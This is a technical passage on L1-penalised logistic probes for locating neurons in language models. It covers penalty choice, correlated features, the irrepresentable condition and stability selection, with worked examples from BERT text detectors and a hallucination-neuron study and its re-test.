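| $C$ | 500 texts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,500 | 5,000 | 7,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 (1.000) | 0 (1.000) | 0 (1.000) | 0 (0.867) | 8 (0.689) | 18 (0.808) |
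| 0.002 | 0 (1.000) | 0 (1.000) | 3 (0.680) | 16 (0.664) | 28 (0.692) | 44 (0.799) |
| 0.005 | 0 (1.000) | 9 (0.433) | 29 (0.510) | 51 (0.617) | 65 (0.684) | 80 (0.751) |
| 0.01 | 9 (0.314) | 29 (0.356) | 54 (0.488) | 78 (0.553) | 97 (0.598) | 123 (0.681) |
| 0.02 | 29 (0.254) | 53 (0.355) | 82 (0.425) | 117 (0.460) | 143 (0.509) | 179 (0.625) |
| 0.05 | 57 (0.205) | 88 (0.282) | 134 (0.310) | 184 (0.353) | 232 (0.414) | 283 (0.535) |

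The scores in the top left corner are perfect only because the probe selected nothing in any of the draws, and two empty sets count as identical. This happened in 42 of the 216 cells across all six generators, and Blicharz and Grunwald mark those cells as degenerate. The 0.867 for 3,500 texts is almost as uninformative, because probably only one of the 15 draws selected anything. The 14 empty draws would then agree perfectly in 91 of the 105 pairs, and the 14 pairs that include the other draw would score 0, giving an average of 91/105, or 0.867.

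The entry condition explains the empty cells. At $C = 0.005$ and $n = 500$, $\lambda = 1/(nC)$ is 0.4, so the first coordinate can enter only if its class means are at least 1.6 standard deviations apart. If its activations are bell-shaped within each class, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.97 for the coordinate on its own. No coordinate separates the classes that well for any of the six generators. At $C = 0.002$ and $n = 2{,}000$, the required gap falls to 1.0, and the probe selects a few coordinates for four generators but none for GPT-2 or Cohere. For those two, the first coordinates enter when the required gap is 0.8.

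The empty cells also help show which penalty the software applied. With the factor of one half in Blicharz and Grunwald's printed formula, a gap of 0.57 would be enough for the probe to select a coordinate at $C = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}500$. Hundreds of coordinates exceed that gap for Mistral and LLaMA, yet the probe selected none in this cell. Scikit-learn's formula requires a gap of 1.14, which is consistent with the empty result.

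Even when $\lambda$ stays the same, larger samples make the selected sets more repeatable. In the four GPT-4 cells with $\lambda = 0.1$, the sets are about equally large, but the Jaccard similarity rises from 0.254 with 500 texts to 0.692 with 5,000, so a set's size is a poor indicator of how repeatable it is. The sets from two draws of 500 texts share about 12 of their 29 coordinates, compared with about 23 of 28 for two draws of 5,000.

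Part of this rise is an artefact, because larger draws from a limited pool share more texts. Blicharz and Grunwald could not test samples of 10,000 because the pool was only large enough for one such draw. If the pool holds about 10,000 texts, two random draws of 500 share about 5% of their texts, two of 5,000 share half, and two of 7,500 share three quarters. The values in the right-hand columns would be lower for datasets with no texts in common.

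The other generators follow the same pattern. With 7,500 texts the results are:

| $C$ | GPT-4 | GPT-2 | MPT | Mistral | LLaMA | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 18 (0.808) | 14 (0.932) | 14 (0.840) | 19 (0.867) | 22 (0.816) | 13 (0.814) |
| 0.002 | 44 (0.799) | 37 (0.833) | 33 (0.832) | 33 (0.860) | 39 (0.840) | 35 (0.762) |
| 0.005 | 80 (0.751) | 103 (0.676) | 78 (0.707) | 78 (0.718) | 78 (0.748) | 88 (0.715) |
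| 0.01 | 123 (0.681) | 183 (0.660) | 130 (0.666) | 145 (0.632) | 120 (0.696) | 172 (0.579) |
| 0.02 | 179 (0.625) | 289 (0.574) | 210 (0.565) | 239 (0.546) | 188 (0.616) | 327 (0.497) |
| 0.05 | 283 (0.535) | 505 (0.489) | 377 (0.477) | 415 (0.482) | 310 (0.534) | 642 (0.443) |

The number of coordinates the probe selects to distinguish Cohere's text from human text rises from 35 in the second row to 642 in the last. Agreement between fits falls as the sets grow, but the number of coordinates that two fits share still rises. For GPT-4, it is about 16 at $C = 0.001$, 69 at 0.005 and 197 at 0.05. The weaker penalty adds some coordinates that are selected again in other draws and many that aren't.

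### Why the best-predicting strength lets in irrelevant features

Choosing the penalty strength that predicts best on held-out data, the obvious method, can fail badly at finding the right features. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, proved this with an example in which only one feature is related to the outcome and the rest are noise. They give the lasso the penalty that predicts best, which in practice one can only estimate. As the sample and the number of features grow, the probability that the lasso selects the wrong set goes to 1. Even with a fixed number of features, the chance of including noise doesn't go away. Under certain conditions, a stronger penalty does recover the right set.

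The cause is the shrinkage that comes with the penalty. Take linear regression with two uncorrelated standardised features, one relevant and one irrelevant. In a finite sample the irrelevant feature has some chance association $m$ with the outcome. A penalty of $\lambda$ makes the relevant weight too small by $\lambda$, which adds $\lambda^2$ to the expected squared error. If $\lambda$ is below $m$, the irrelevant feature gets a weight of $m - \lambda$, which adds $(m-\lambda)^2$. Leaving aside chance error in the relevant weight, the quantity to minimise is

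$$\lambda^2 + (m-\lambda)^2$$

and its minimum is at $\lambda = m/2$. A penalty of $m$ would have kept the irrelevant feature out. But just below $m$ that feature has a tiny weight and does almost no harm, while the relevant weight benefits from every reduction in $\lambda$. For prediction it is worth letting some noise in.

To keep out irrelevant features, the penalty $\lambda$ must exceed the largest $|c_j|$ they produce by chance. At the start of a logistic path with balanced classes, the residuals are $\pm\frac12$, so $c_j$ for an irrelevant standardised feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Among 9,216 independent irrelevant features, the largest $|c_j|$ is typically about 3.9 standard deviations, or 0.022 for 7,500 texts. The BERT grid has $\lambda = 0.027$ at $C = 0.005$ and 0.013 at $C = 0.01$, so $C = 0.005$ is the weakest of its penalties that would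 keep such features out at the first step. With 500 texts the limit is 0.087, just below the $\lambda$ of 0.1 that gave such poor agreement between draws. These limits are rough, since BERT's coordinates are correlated and the residuals shrink as the probe improves. For 2,000 examples and the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B, the largest gap between the classes that an irrelevant neuron would show by chance is about 0.21 standard deviations.

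More data reduces this kind of luck, but shrinkage can bring in irrelevant features even when the outcome has no noise. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent features, 200 of which had a large effect. Ranking the features by their ordinary least-squares weights put all 200 at the top. Over 100 repetitions, the lasso selected an average of only about 32 of them before its first irrelevant feature. By the time it had selected all 200, about 15% of the features in its selected set were irrelevant.

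Su and colleagues explain that the penalty shrinks every selected weight, so part of each selected feature's effect stays in the residual. When many features are selected, these remaining effects add up and act like extra noise. Some irrelevant features then correlate with this noise by chance, strongly enough to pass the threshold. They state that L1-penalised logistic regression has the same problem. Ranking each feature by its own association with the outcome has it too, because the effects of all the other relevant features then act as noise.

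The problem is much smaller when few features are relevant. In further simulations by Su and colleagues, the first false feature entered clearly too early, on average, only when the number of relevant features exceeded about $n/(2\ln p)$, which is 78 for 2,000 examples and 348,160 neurons. A few dozen relevant neurons would fall below that threshold, but the simulations used independent features and very strong effects, and activations have neither.

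The theory also clearly defines a false discovery as a feature that is independent of the outcome. But probably few neurons in a language model are completely independent of whether its answer is correct. Many of the features selected under a weak penalty may be weakly informative rather than irrelevant, which makes it harder to say where the list should end.

### Rules for choosing the strength

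**Cross-validated prediction.** Vaddi and Vaddi tried $C$ = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 in each subject area and kept the value with the best cross-validated AUROC. This is a good rule for building a detector. As a rule for finding neurons it has the weakness just described, and steps of a factor of ten leave a lot of the path unexplored. When they refitted each probe with five random seeds, the selected sets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467. (Fits to identical data should select the same neurons apart from numerical error, so the seeds presumably changed the training split too.)

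The proof by Meinshausen and Bühlmann concerns squared error, whereas AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks examples, so shrinking all weights by the same proportion doesn't change it. But an L1 penalty shrinks the weights of weak features proportionally more than those of strong ones, which changes the ranking, so choosing the penalty by AUROC is still somewhat biased towards a weaker one. Refitting the selected features without the L1 term before measuring accuracy can reduce this bias, because a weaker penalty then improves the score only if the extra features help.

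**A cost per feature.** A second approach charges a fixed price for each selected feature, whatever the size of its weight. Three standard criteria differ mainly in the price. To be worth including, a feature has to reduce the summed loss by at least

- 1 under the Akaike information criterion (AIC),
- $\frac12\ln n$ under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), or
- $\ln p$ under the risk inflation criterion (RIC).

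With 2,000 examples and 348,160 features, the penalties per feature are 1 for AIC, 3.8 for BIC and 12.8 for RIC. RIC's penalty is roughly the largest log-likelihood gain that any of $p$ irrelevant features would produce by chance, so only RIC accounts for the number of features searched. AIC and the $C_p$ statistic, which Efron and colleagues use to pick a point on the path, aim at good prediction, so neither is a safeguard against irrelevant features.

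A penalty on the number of selected features avoids the shrinkage problem in principle. Su and colleagues prove that, with strong enough effects and the right penalty strength, it separates relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly in the setting where the lasso can't. However, their result assumes a search over all possible subsets, which is infeasible for a whole network. The practical version scores only the feature sets along the L1 path. If an irrelevant feature entered the path before a relevant one, no penalty strength will correct their order.

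**Agreement across resamples.** Among settings that selected at least 50 coordinates per draw, Blicharz and Grunwald chose the one with the highest Jaccard similarity for the worst of the six generators. Without that minimum, the rule would have chosen a setting that selected no coordinates. The minimum also determined the choice among the non-empty settings. At $C = 0.002$ and 7,500 texts, agreement was higher for every generator than at the chosen $C = 0.005$, but the sets had only 33 to 44 coordinates. (The paper's text gives fewer than 22 for this setting, which is true only of $C = 0.001$.) They set the minimum because they wanted larger sets for their later experiments, which is reasonable but unrelated to how many coordinates carry the signal.

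Agreement also doesn't distinguish relevant features from consistent confounders. If AI texts in a dataset were always longer than human ones, coordinates that track length would be selected in every resample. Still, agreement is the only one of the three rules that directly measures whether the feature list is repeatable, so a study that publishes a list should report agreement whichever rule it uses.

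### How the hallucination-neuron study chose its neurons

Gao and colleagues used a fourth rule, in which the choice depends partly on the model's own behaviour. Their training data were 2,000 TriviaQA questions that the model answered correctly in all ten samples or wrongly in all ten. They excluded questions where the model responded that it didn't know, and used GPT-4o to mark the words in each response that stated the answer.

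Each response gives two rows of CETT scores, one averaged over its answer tokens and one over its other tokens. That makes 4,000 rows in four equal groups. Only the answer tokens of false responses have label 1, and the other three groups serve as negatives. (The printed label formula has true and false answers the wrong way round. The text of the paper and the README of Gao and colleagues' code agree on the version given here.)

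The extra negatives can also lead the probe to select neurons that merely mark where the answer is. For example, a neuron might contribute one unit on answer tokens, whether the answer is true or false, and nothing elsewhere. Its mean is 1 in the positive group and 1/3 over the three negative groups, so it has a gap of 2/3 even though it can't tell true answers from false ones. In a plain comparison of false and true answer tokens, its gap would be zero. For a neuron that is active throughout false responses, the extra negatives reduce the gap from 1 to 2/3. The labels do favour neurons that respond only to false answers, which have a gap of 1 in either comparison. The README recommends the plain comparison, and an L2 penalty, to anyone who only wants an accurate detector.

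Gao and colleagues choose the $C$ that maximizes the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA while the selected neurons are suppressed. They argue that too small a $C$ would miss hallucination neurons and too large a $C$ would include neurons that the model needs for language in general. The TriviaQA term works as a kind of sparsity penalty, but it depends on what the selected neurons do in the model rather than on how many there are.

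This makes sense if the aim is to find a set of neurons that one can safely suppress. But it makes later causal claims harder to support, because an intervention on the model has already helped to choose the set. If suppressing the neurons leaves the model's TriviaQA performance intact, that isn't independent evidence that they are separate from its general abilities, since the rule favoured sets with that property. The sum also gives one point of detection accuracy the same weight as one point of question answering, and a different weighting could give a different set.

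The study's other causal results are less affected. The search tunes only $C$, and it did not target the behaviour tested in the later experiments, such as accepting false premises or giving in to a user's doubts (though one of those benchmarks takes some of its questions from TriviaQA). The main worry is the comparison with other neurons, because a random set of the same size was not selected for being harmless to suppress and may disrupt the model more for that reason alone. A fairer control would choose among many random sets by the same rule. It would be simpler still to choose $C$ without any intervention and keep all the suppression experiments for testing.

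The number of hallucination neurons also depends on these choices. Gao and colleagues report a share of 0.10 per thousand for Gemma 3 4B, which is about 35 neurons. Cavus and colleagues re-tested the same model on TriviaQA at $C = 1.0$ and found 9, then 10 in a second run. The example command in Gao and colleagues' README also uses $C = 1.0$, but their search may have produced a different value for this model. Even with the same $C$, using 4,000 rows instead of about 2,000 would halve $\lambda$.

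Cavus and colleagues also labelled the data differently, giving each response a single label instead of treating its answer tokens and other tokens as separate examples, and judging correctness by matching text strings. They counted every neuron with a non-zero weight, whereas Gao and colleagues define hallucination neurons as those with positive weights. This broader rule can't explain why the re-test found fewer neurons. Both sets predict reasonably well. The original neurons gave an accuracy of 76.9% on balanced TriviaQA data, and the nine from the re-test gave a balanced accuracy of 71.2%. Because the evaluation data also differed, we can't tell from the gap of about six points whether the other 26 or so neurons improve prediction.

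## What happens when several features carry the same information

An L1 probe can give zero weight to a neuron that predicts the label well and a non-zero weight to one that carries no information about the label. Both happen most often when features are correlated, as a network's activations usually are.

### Predicting alone and adding to the others

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, define two kinds of importance that help here. Let $v(S)$ be the reduction in prediction error that the best possible predictor achieves with the features in set $S$, compared with the best constant guess. Then for feature $j$

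$$\text{marginal}_j = v(\{j\}), \qquad \text{conditional}_j = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all except } j)$$

Marginal importance is what the feature achieves alone. Conditional importance is what it adds once all the other features are available.

Suppose that, in a linear regression with standardised variables, neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.98 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome. Either neuron alone explains 36% of the outcome's variance. Together they explain 36.4%, so each has a conditional importance of about 0.4%, a hundredth of its marginal importance. A researcher who asks which neurons carry the information should name both, even though removing either one alone would barely worsen the predictions.

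In the less familiar opposite case, a feature has no marginal importance but a lot of conditional importance. Suppose neuron D's activation is the sum, in equal parts, of a task signal and an unrelated effect of text length, and neuron E tracks only text length. E alone predicts nothing about the task, but subtracting it from D leaves only the task signal, which raises the explained variance from 50% to 100%. As the penalty weakens, the lasso selects D at $\lambda = 0.71$ and then E, with a negative weight, at $\lambda = 0.29$. Anyone who reads the selected set as a list of task neurons will therefore include E, even though it tracks only text length.

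An L1 fit measures something closer to conditional importance than to marginal association. At the start of the path, the entry condition tests a feature's marginal association with the outcome, but the test becomes more conditional as each feature enters the probe. It never measures conditional importance exactly. If two neurons are exact copies, each has zero conditional importance because dropping either one loses no information, but the probe has to keep at least one of them to use the information they carry.

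The documentation of *xplainfi* (2026), an R package for feature importance, treats marginal versus conditional association as a central distinction among methods, and describes conditional association as substantially harder to estimate. According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), a non-zero conditional feature importance score implies that the feature depends on the outcome even given all the other features. A non-zero L1 weight does not imply this.

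### Two nearly identical neurons

If two features are exact copies and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on their shared signal, it can split that weight as 1 and 0, 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.5 and 0.5. All three splits give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty of 1. But their sums of squared weights are 1, 0.58 and 0.5, so an L2 penalty has a unique minimum at equal shares. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves more generally that any strictly convex penalty gives identical features identical weights, while under an L1 penalty every split with matching signs is equally good. The elastic net penalty is strictly convex whenever it includes an L2 term.

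Real neurons are never exact copies, so there is no exact tie, and some small difference has to settle which one the probe selects. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average products of A and B with the outcome in a given sample, and $r$ the correlation between the two neurons. When both have positive weights, subtracting one optimality condition from the other gives

$$w_A - w_B = \frac{a-b}{1-r+\lambda_2}$$

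where $\lambda_2$ is the strength of the L2 part of the penalty, $\lambda(1-\rho)$ in scikit-learn's notation. Under a pure L1 penalty $\lambda_2$ is zero. With $r = 0.98$, the denominator is then 0.02, and the fit magnifies any difference between the neurons 50 times.

A and B are equally good in the population, but in a sample of 2,000 texts their average products with the outcome will typically differ by about 0.004 by chance. If the sample gives $a = 0.602$ and $b = 0.598$, then under a pure L1 penalty A enters at $\lambda = 0.602$, and B doesn't enter until $\lambda$ falls to 0.402. The table shows the weights at $\lambda = 0.45$ for different mixes of the two penalties.

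| Penalty | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| Pure L1 ($\rho = 1$) | 0.152 | 0 |
| Elastic net, $\rho = 0.9$ | 0.127 | 0.066 |
| Elastic net, $\rho = 0.5$ | 0.178 | 0.162 |
| Pure L2 ($\rho = 0$) | 0.251 | 0.243 |

In another sample of 2,000 texts, chance is as likely to favour neuron B, in which case the probe selects B instead of A. Two researchers with different samples can therefore report different neurons, even though both of their probes are correct.

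When two neurons are very similar, the probe's choice between them hardly affects prediction, but it does affect the list of selected neurons. The more similar they are, the more completely the fit excludes one of them, because $1-r$ shrinks faster than the chance difference does. With a correlation of 0.999, a typical chance difference is enough to keep the weaker neuron out along almost the whole path. A neuron with many near-copies is rarely selected in any case, and when researchers refit on subsamples, the copies split the selections.

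### A useless feature that more data does not remove

With A and B, the probe at least selects a neuron that predicts the outcome. Correlation can also make it select a neuron that is unnecessary for predicting the outcome, and a larger sample does not prevent this.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when this happens. Suppose the outcome depends on a set $S$ of relevant features and on nothing else apart from noise. Let $C_{SS}$ be the matrix of correlations among the relevant features, $C_{jS}$ the row of correlations between a useless feature $j$ and the relevant ones, and $\text{sign}(w_S)$ the column of signs of the true weights. The irrepresentable condition is

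$$\left| C_{jS}\, C_{SS}^{-1}\, \text{sign}(w_S) \right| < 1 \quad \text{for every useless feature } j$$

The product $C_{jS}C_{SS}^{-1}$ contains the weights for predicting the useless feature from the relevant ones. The condition requires that, after each weight is multiplied by the sign of the relevant feature's true effect, the sum has an absolute value less than 1. This limits how much of a useless feature the relevant ones can reproduce.

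Zhao and Yu prove that if the condition holds with some margin, a suitable penalty finds the right features, with the right signs, with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. If it fails, no penalty does, even one chosen after looking at the data. (The proof that the condition is necessary assumes a fixed number of features.)

The mixed neuron M from the earlier path example makes a small test case. M has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two uncorrelated neurons, Q and R. Now let the outcome be exactly $Q + R$, so that M is useless once Q and R are available. Predicting M from Q and R gives weights of 0.6 and 0.6. They add up to 1.2, and the condition fails. With unlimited data, the lasso solutions are:

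| $\lambda$ | Weight of Q | Weight of R | Weight of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The probe selects M at every penalty strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.2 because of shrinkage. If the probe used only Q and R, the penalty would reduce each weight to $1-\lambda$ and leave $\lambda(Q+R)$ in the residual. M's average product with that residual is $1.2\lambda$, which always exceeds the threshold of $\lambda$.

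Whether the lasso selects M also depends on the signs of the true weights. If the outcome were $Q - R$, the sum would be $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$ and the lasso would leave M out. Zhao and Yu demonstrate this with 1,000 simulated observations in which an irrelevant feature is the sum of two thirds of each of two relevant features, plus noise. When the true weights were 2 and 3, the lasso selected the irrelevant feature first and never dropped it. When they were −2 and 3, the lasso excluded it at a suitable penalty.

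Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010), in *Stability selection*, use an example with the same structure among 200 features, and write that when the condition fails, one can only hope that the weights as a whole are close to the true ones. The weights in the table are close. At $\lambda = 0.07$, M's weight is tiny, and a cut-off of 0.1 would remove it. But one has to know where to put the cut-off, and in a finite sample, setting the penalty too low lets in noise.

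Logistic probes have the same problem. For L1-penalised logistic regression, *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression* (2010) imposes a similar condition on the Fisher information matrix, which takes the place of the correlation matrix and gives more weight to examples whose predicted probability is close to 0.5.

Zhao and Yu tested how often the condition holds by drawing 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of several sizes. With 8 features, one of them relevant, it always held. With 256 features, it held in 19.5% of cases if 32 were relevant and in none if 64 were, although the typical correlation in those larger matrices is only about 0.06. They also show that the condition always holds if no two features have a correlation of $1/(2q-1)$ or more, where $q$ is the number of relevant features. For ten relevant neurons, that limit is 0.053. The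 condition can still hold above the limit, and is more likely to when very few features are relevant. But nobody can check it for a real network, because that would require knowing the relevant neurons in advance, and I would not rely on it for features that correlate at 0.7 or more.

### The re-test of the hallucination neurons

Cavus and colleagues examined how much these problems affect the hallucination neurons of Gao and colleagues. They tested Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, on 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, the biomedical BioASQ, and NQ-Open, whose questions come from the web. Like Gao and colleagues, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all ten samples or incorrectly in all ten. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so some of the selected neurons may track refusing rather than hallucinating.

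The probes predicted well on BioASQ, with AUROCs of 0.974 for Gemma and 0.955 for MedGemma, and poorly on NQ-Open, with 0.628 and 0.612. The MedGemma probes had four neurons for TriviaQA, seven for BioASQ and two for NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues then ran three checks on the Gemma probes, using a second TriviaQA run that had selected ten neurons:

| Question set | Selected neurons | With a partner above 0.7 | Bootstrap Jaccard | Also top-ranked under L2 |
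|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one unselected neuron across the training data. The highest was 0.973. Chance can't explain correlations this strong, because the best match among 348,160 unrelated neurons over 2,000 texts would typically be around 0.1. A shared association with the label can't fully explain them either. If two neurons had only the label in common, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with it. Even two neurons that each predicted the label as well as the whole BioASQ probe would reach only about 0.65, assuming balanced classes and bell-shaped scores.

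Some of the correlation may come from the CETT score itself, since all neurons in a layer have the same denominator, and a text with a small layer output raises all their scores together. More importantly, a correlated partner may not be a substitute. If a selected neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, a partner that correlates with it at 0.7 could still have zero correlation with the label. At 0.973, the partner's correlation with the label must be between 0.29 and 0.69. So the check shows that substitutes are likely, but certain only near the top of the range. Swapping each selected neuron for its partner and refitting the probe would show whether the partners work as substitutes. Counting how many randomly chosen neurons have a partner above 0.7 would also help. If nearly all do, the result describes Gemma's activations in general more than the hallucination neurons.

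**Stability under resampling.** Each probe was refitted on five bootstrap samples (random draws from the training data with replacement), and the Jaccard similarity between the selected sets of neurons was averaged over all pairs of fits. For sets of ten, a value of 0.47 means that two fits share between six and seven neurons on average. This is far more than expected by chance, so the data favour some neurons over others, but three or four in ten depend on the draw.

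Selection can be unstable because some neurons are near-copies and the probe selects different ones from one fit to the next, or because weak neurons are close to the entry threshold. The second explanation seems plausible for NQ-Open, where the probe barely works. One could distinguish the two causes by checking whether the neurons that drop out correlate with the ones that replace them.

Finally, they fitted a probe with an L2 penalty, ranked all neurons by absolute weight, and took as many from the top as the L1 probe had selected. Only 0 to 25% of the L1 probe's choices were among them. This low overlap is expected when neurons are redundant. If 50 near-copies carry one signal, an L2 penalty gives each about a fiftieth of the group's weight, so a lone neuron with a much smaller effect can outrank all of them. An L1 penalty may instead give one copy nearly all the weight.

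But the two rankings would differ somewhat even without near-copies. When an L2 penalty is strong, each weight is roughly proportional to the neuron's own association with the label, so the ranking is close to a ranking by marginal importance. Low overlap then shows mainly that the neurons with high marginal importance differ from those with high conditional importance. The BERT study supports this, since its L1 sets had little in common with a ranking by single-neuron AUROC.

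Cavus and colleagues set a warning level for each of the three checks: more than about 30% of neurons with a partner above 0.7, a Jaccard similarity below 0.7, and an L2 overlap below 50%. All three probes cross all three levels. The paper calls the levels "empirical guidelines calibrated to current methodology rather than principled bounds". That caveat matters for the Jaccard level, which BioASQ misses by 0.01 and which is much stricter for small sets. Two fits that differ by one neuron each score 0.82 if they have ten neurons, but 0.60 if they have four. The correlation result doesn't depend on such details, because 19 of 22 is far above 30%.

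### A good detector need not be unique

This redundancy does not make a sparse probe worse at detection. Eight neurons that separate right from wrong BioASQ answers with an AUROC of 0.974 are useful even if eight others would work equally well. Cavus and colleagues accept this, describing their findings as refining the original claim and asking researchers to evaluate detection and localisation separately.

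In BERT, the coordinates selected by L1 have high marginal importance as a group but almost no conditional importance. Blicharz and Grunwald retrained a probe on only the 45 to 62 coordinates selected in most of their fits, and it reached 86.5 to 97.2% accuracy, depending on the text generator. When they instead kept the full probe and replaced the L1-selected coordinates with their averages, accuracy fell by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators and by 1.06 points for Cohere. They call the selected coordinates "one sufficient subspace among others".

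Even when several sets of neurons carry the same information, a selected set can carry more of it than most others. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes on very small random subsets of neurons could tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences to some extent, which suggests that the signal is spread over most layers. Neurons selected by an L1 penalty did better, and their advantage grew as the subsets got smaller. A probe on about ten of them worked well.

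Redundancy can cause problems when researchers study or intervene on individual neurons. If neurons A and B carry the same information, a researcher who studies what A responds to may miss that B responds to the same inputs, and one who suppresses A may see no effect because B is still active.

### Remedies

The elastic net is the standard remedy. It works because even a small $\lambda_2$ makes the denominator in the formula for A and B much larger than $1-r$, so chance differences no longer decide which neuron the probe keeps. In one of Zou and Hastie's simulations, 15 of the 40 features were relevant, in three groups of five near-copies. The lasso kept a median of 11 features and the elastic net kept 16, and the elastic net's median prediction error was about a quarter lower.

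The L2 penalty also changes what selection means, because Zou and Hastie show that as $\lambda_2$ grows, the elastic net turns into a simple threshold on each feature's own association with the outcome. A researcher who sets the mix of L1 and L2 is therefore partly choosing between conditional and marginal importance, and can't base that choice on cross-validated accuracy. The elastic net also doesn't keep out useless features like M, because it shrinks Q and R more and so leaves more of the outcome unexplained. At $\lambda = 0.35$ and $\rho = 0.5$, M's association with what Q and R leave unexplained is twice the entry threshold, compared with 1.2 times under a pure L1 penalty.

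Another approach is to group correlated features before fitting and give the probe one average per group. Zou and Hastie cite several studies that did this with genes, for example by hierarchical clustering. With A and B merged into one feature, noise can no longer affect which of the two the probe selects, and the average predicts slightly better than either neuron. However, grouping adds an arbitrary setting, the correlation at which two neurons are grouped together. Groups can also form chains, in which A resembles B and B resembles C but A and C have little in common. For Gemma 3 4B, the full table of correlations would have about 60 billion entries, so grouping all the features first takes a lot of computation.

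Selecting neurons first and grouping them afterwards takes much less computation. Correlating ten selected neurons with all the others takes about 3.5 million correlations, which Cavus and colleagues already had to compute for their first check. A study could then publish each selected neuron together with its close partners, their layers, and the probe's accuracy when a partner takes its place. Similarly, for repeated fits, Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often at least one member of a related group is selected. If neuron A appears in half of the fits and neuron B in the other half, their group appears in all of them. A finding about the group localises the information less precisely than one about neuron A, but the next sample is likely to confirm it. If the partners are scattered over many layers, the reader also learns that the information isn't in one place.

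## How stability selection works and what error it controls

Stability selection measures how much a probe's choice of features varies from one sample to the next. Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced the method in 2010 and proved an upper bound on the expected number of false selections. Their proof relies on assumptions that neural activations probably violate, and much of the later work is aimed at replacing those assumptions or tightening the bound.

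### The algorithm

Stability selection works with any selector whose strictness one can adjust. With an L1 probe, the steps are:

1. Draw half of the examples at random, without replacement.
2. Fit the probe on that half, at one penalty strength $\lambda$ or at several, and record which features get a non-zero weight.
3. Repeat this about 100 times. The selection frequency $\hat\pi_j(\lambda)$ is the share of the fits at strength $\lambda$ that select feature $j$.
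4. Keep every feature whose selection frequency reaches a threshold $\tau$ at one or more of the penalty strengths.

If $\Lambda$ stands for the penalty strengths tried, the final set is

$$\hat S_\tau = \{\, j : \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \hat\pi_j(\lambda) \ge \tau \,\}$$

Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest a $\tau$ between 0.6 and 0.9. They estimate that when there are more features than examples, 100 half-sample fits take about as much computation as 25 full fits, or about three times as much as tenfold cross-validation.

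In scikit-learn, $\lambda = 1/(nC)$, so a fixed $C$ gives twice the $\lambda$ on half the data. Reusing the $C$ from a fit on the full dataset therefore gives selection frequencies for a more heavily penalized probe than the original. Doubling $C$ for the half-samples keeps $\lambda$ the same.

### A test with known noise

The main example in Meinshausen and Bühlmann's 2010 paper uses 115 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, with data on the activity of 4,088 genes and each sample's rate of riboflavin (vitamin B2) production. They picked six genes at random from the 200 most strongly associated with production and shuffled the values of all the others across samples. They used the same shuffle for all of these other genes, which preserved the correlations among them but broke their link with riboflavin production.

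Three of the six intact genes stood out on the lasso path, but any penalty weak enough to select all six also selected many shuffled genes. The penalty that cross-validation chose selected 14 shuffled genes. In a plot of selection frequencies instead of weights, at least four of the intact genes stood out clearly.

It isn't certain that a method should select all six genes. In the discussion printed with the paper, Ahmed and Richardson report a regression on the six intact genes alone. Only one gene had a p-value below 0.05, and three had p-values below 0.10. Several of the six probably carry overlapping information, so a method that measures what each gene adds to the others could reasonably select only three.

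### Random penalties

Refitting on half-samples doesn't prevent every kind of false selection. The mixed neuron M from the previous section is useless once Q and R are in the probe, yet the lasso selects it at almost every penalty strength, even with unlimited data. The lasso would therefore select M in nearly all half-samples, and M would pass any threshold.

For such cases Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed the randomised lasso. In each fit, feature $j$ gets its own penalty $\lambda/W_j$, where $W_j$ is a random number between some $\alpha$ and 1. This is equivalent to multiplying each feature by its $W_j$ and running an ordinary lasso. A single such fit isn't useful, but over many fits, features that depend on a favourable combination of penalties drop out some of the time.

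In the example with M, suppose each $W_j$ is ½ or 1 with equal probability, so each neuron's penalty is $2\lambda$ or $\lambda$, and let $\lambda$ be small. A fit on Q and R, with penalties $\lambda_Q$ and $\lambda_R$, leaves a residual of $\lambda_Q Q + \lambda_R R$. M has a correlation of 0.6 with each, so its average product with the residual is $0.6(\lambda_Q + \lambda_R)$. The fit leaves M out if this product doesn't exceed M's own penalty.

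| Penalty on M | Penalties on Q and R | M's average product with the residual | Does M enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | any | at least $1.2\lambda$ | yes |
| $2\lambda$ | both $\lambda$ | $1.2\lambda$ | no |
| $2\lambda$ | one $\lambda$, one $2\lambda$ | $1.8\lambda$ | no |
| $2\lambda$ | both $2\lambda$ | $2.4\lambda$ | yes |

M is absent from three eighths of the fits, so its selection frequency falls from 100% to 62.5%, while Q and R stay at 100%. A 90% threshold now excludes M and keeps Q and R, but a 60% threshold still keeps all three.

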